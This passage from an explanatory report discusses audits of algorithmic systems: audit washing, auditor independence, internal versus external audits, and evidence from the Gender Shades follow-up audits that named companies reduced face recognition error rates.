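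A narrow audit can still be worthwhile if it is cheap and its report makes the limited scope clear, but other people may read more into it than it shows. Jin and colleagues cite *U.S. v. Anderson*, in which a court treated a DNA program's compliance with published standards as a reason to admit its results. They use the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. To prevent this, they recommend that standards specify who must do what and the minimum testing required. They also want people other than the laboratories to help write the standards, because laboratories have an interest in keeping them flexible.

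Auditors may also depend on the organisation they are auditing. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The forensic laboratories were even less independent, because they themselves tested the software they wanted to use.

When an organisation audits its own system, its staff already know the system, can see everything and may find a fault before it harms anyone. Verma and colleagues point out that an external audit after launch can come too late to prevent damage. But they note that outsiders don't regard internal audits as independent, and that organisations rarely publish the results.

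Auditors sometimes criticise the clients who pay them. Deloitte criticised the Australian department that had hired it, though the faulty references in its report showed carelessness. For the housing grant, the council could choose the auditor, pay from its own budget and publish the report in full, so that neither the contractor nor the department running the grant controls the auditor's next contract.

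Even a clear finding may not lead to correction. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority went ahead with a face recognition programme even though its pilot had a reported error rate of 100%.

### Do audits change practice?

The best-known evidence that audit findings can lead to corrections comes from face recognition. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three named companies' software for telling men from women in photographs. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding two companies.

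| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit had released new versions and improved substantially. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't tested, suggest that being named made a difference. But neither company had an earlier score, so it's unclear whether they were also improving. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to them.

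These companies wanted to sell their software, so bad publicity gave them a reason to fix it quickly. A benefits agency has no competitors, so its reasons to act have to come from a court, a legislature or its own rules. Australia's employment department had repaid hundreds of people within four months of the Ombudsman's report, but it had paused the cancellations a year earlier on legal advice, so the report doesn't fully explain the correction.

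Critics of audits can fairly reply that the successes are the cases people hear about. Nobody has a complete record of the audits that operators ignored.

The council can make its own audit harder to ignore by deciding the consequences before it sees the results. For instance, it could require that if more than 1% of sampled decisions are wrongful refusals, the program must stop refusing people that day and the city must recompute every case within 30 days. The department would then have to ask the council in public for permission to delay a correction.
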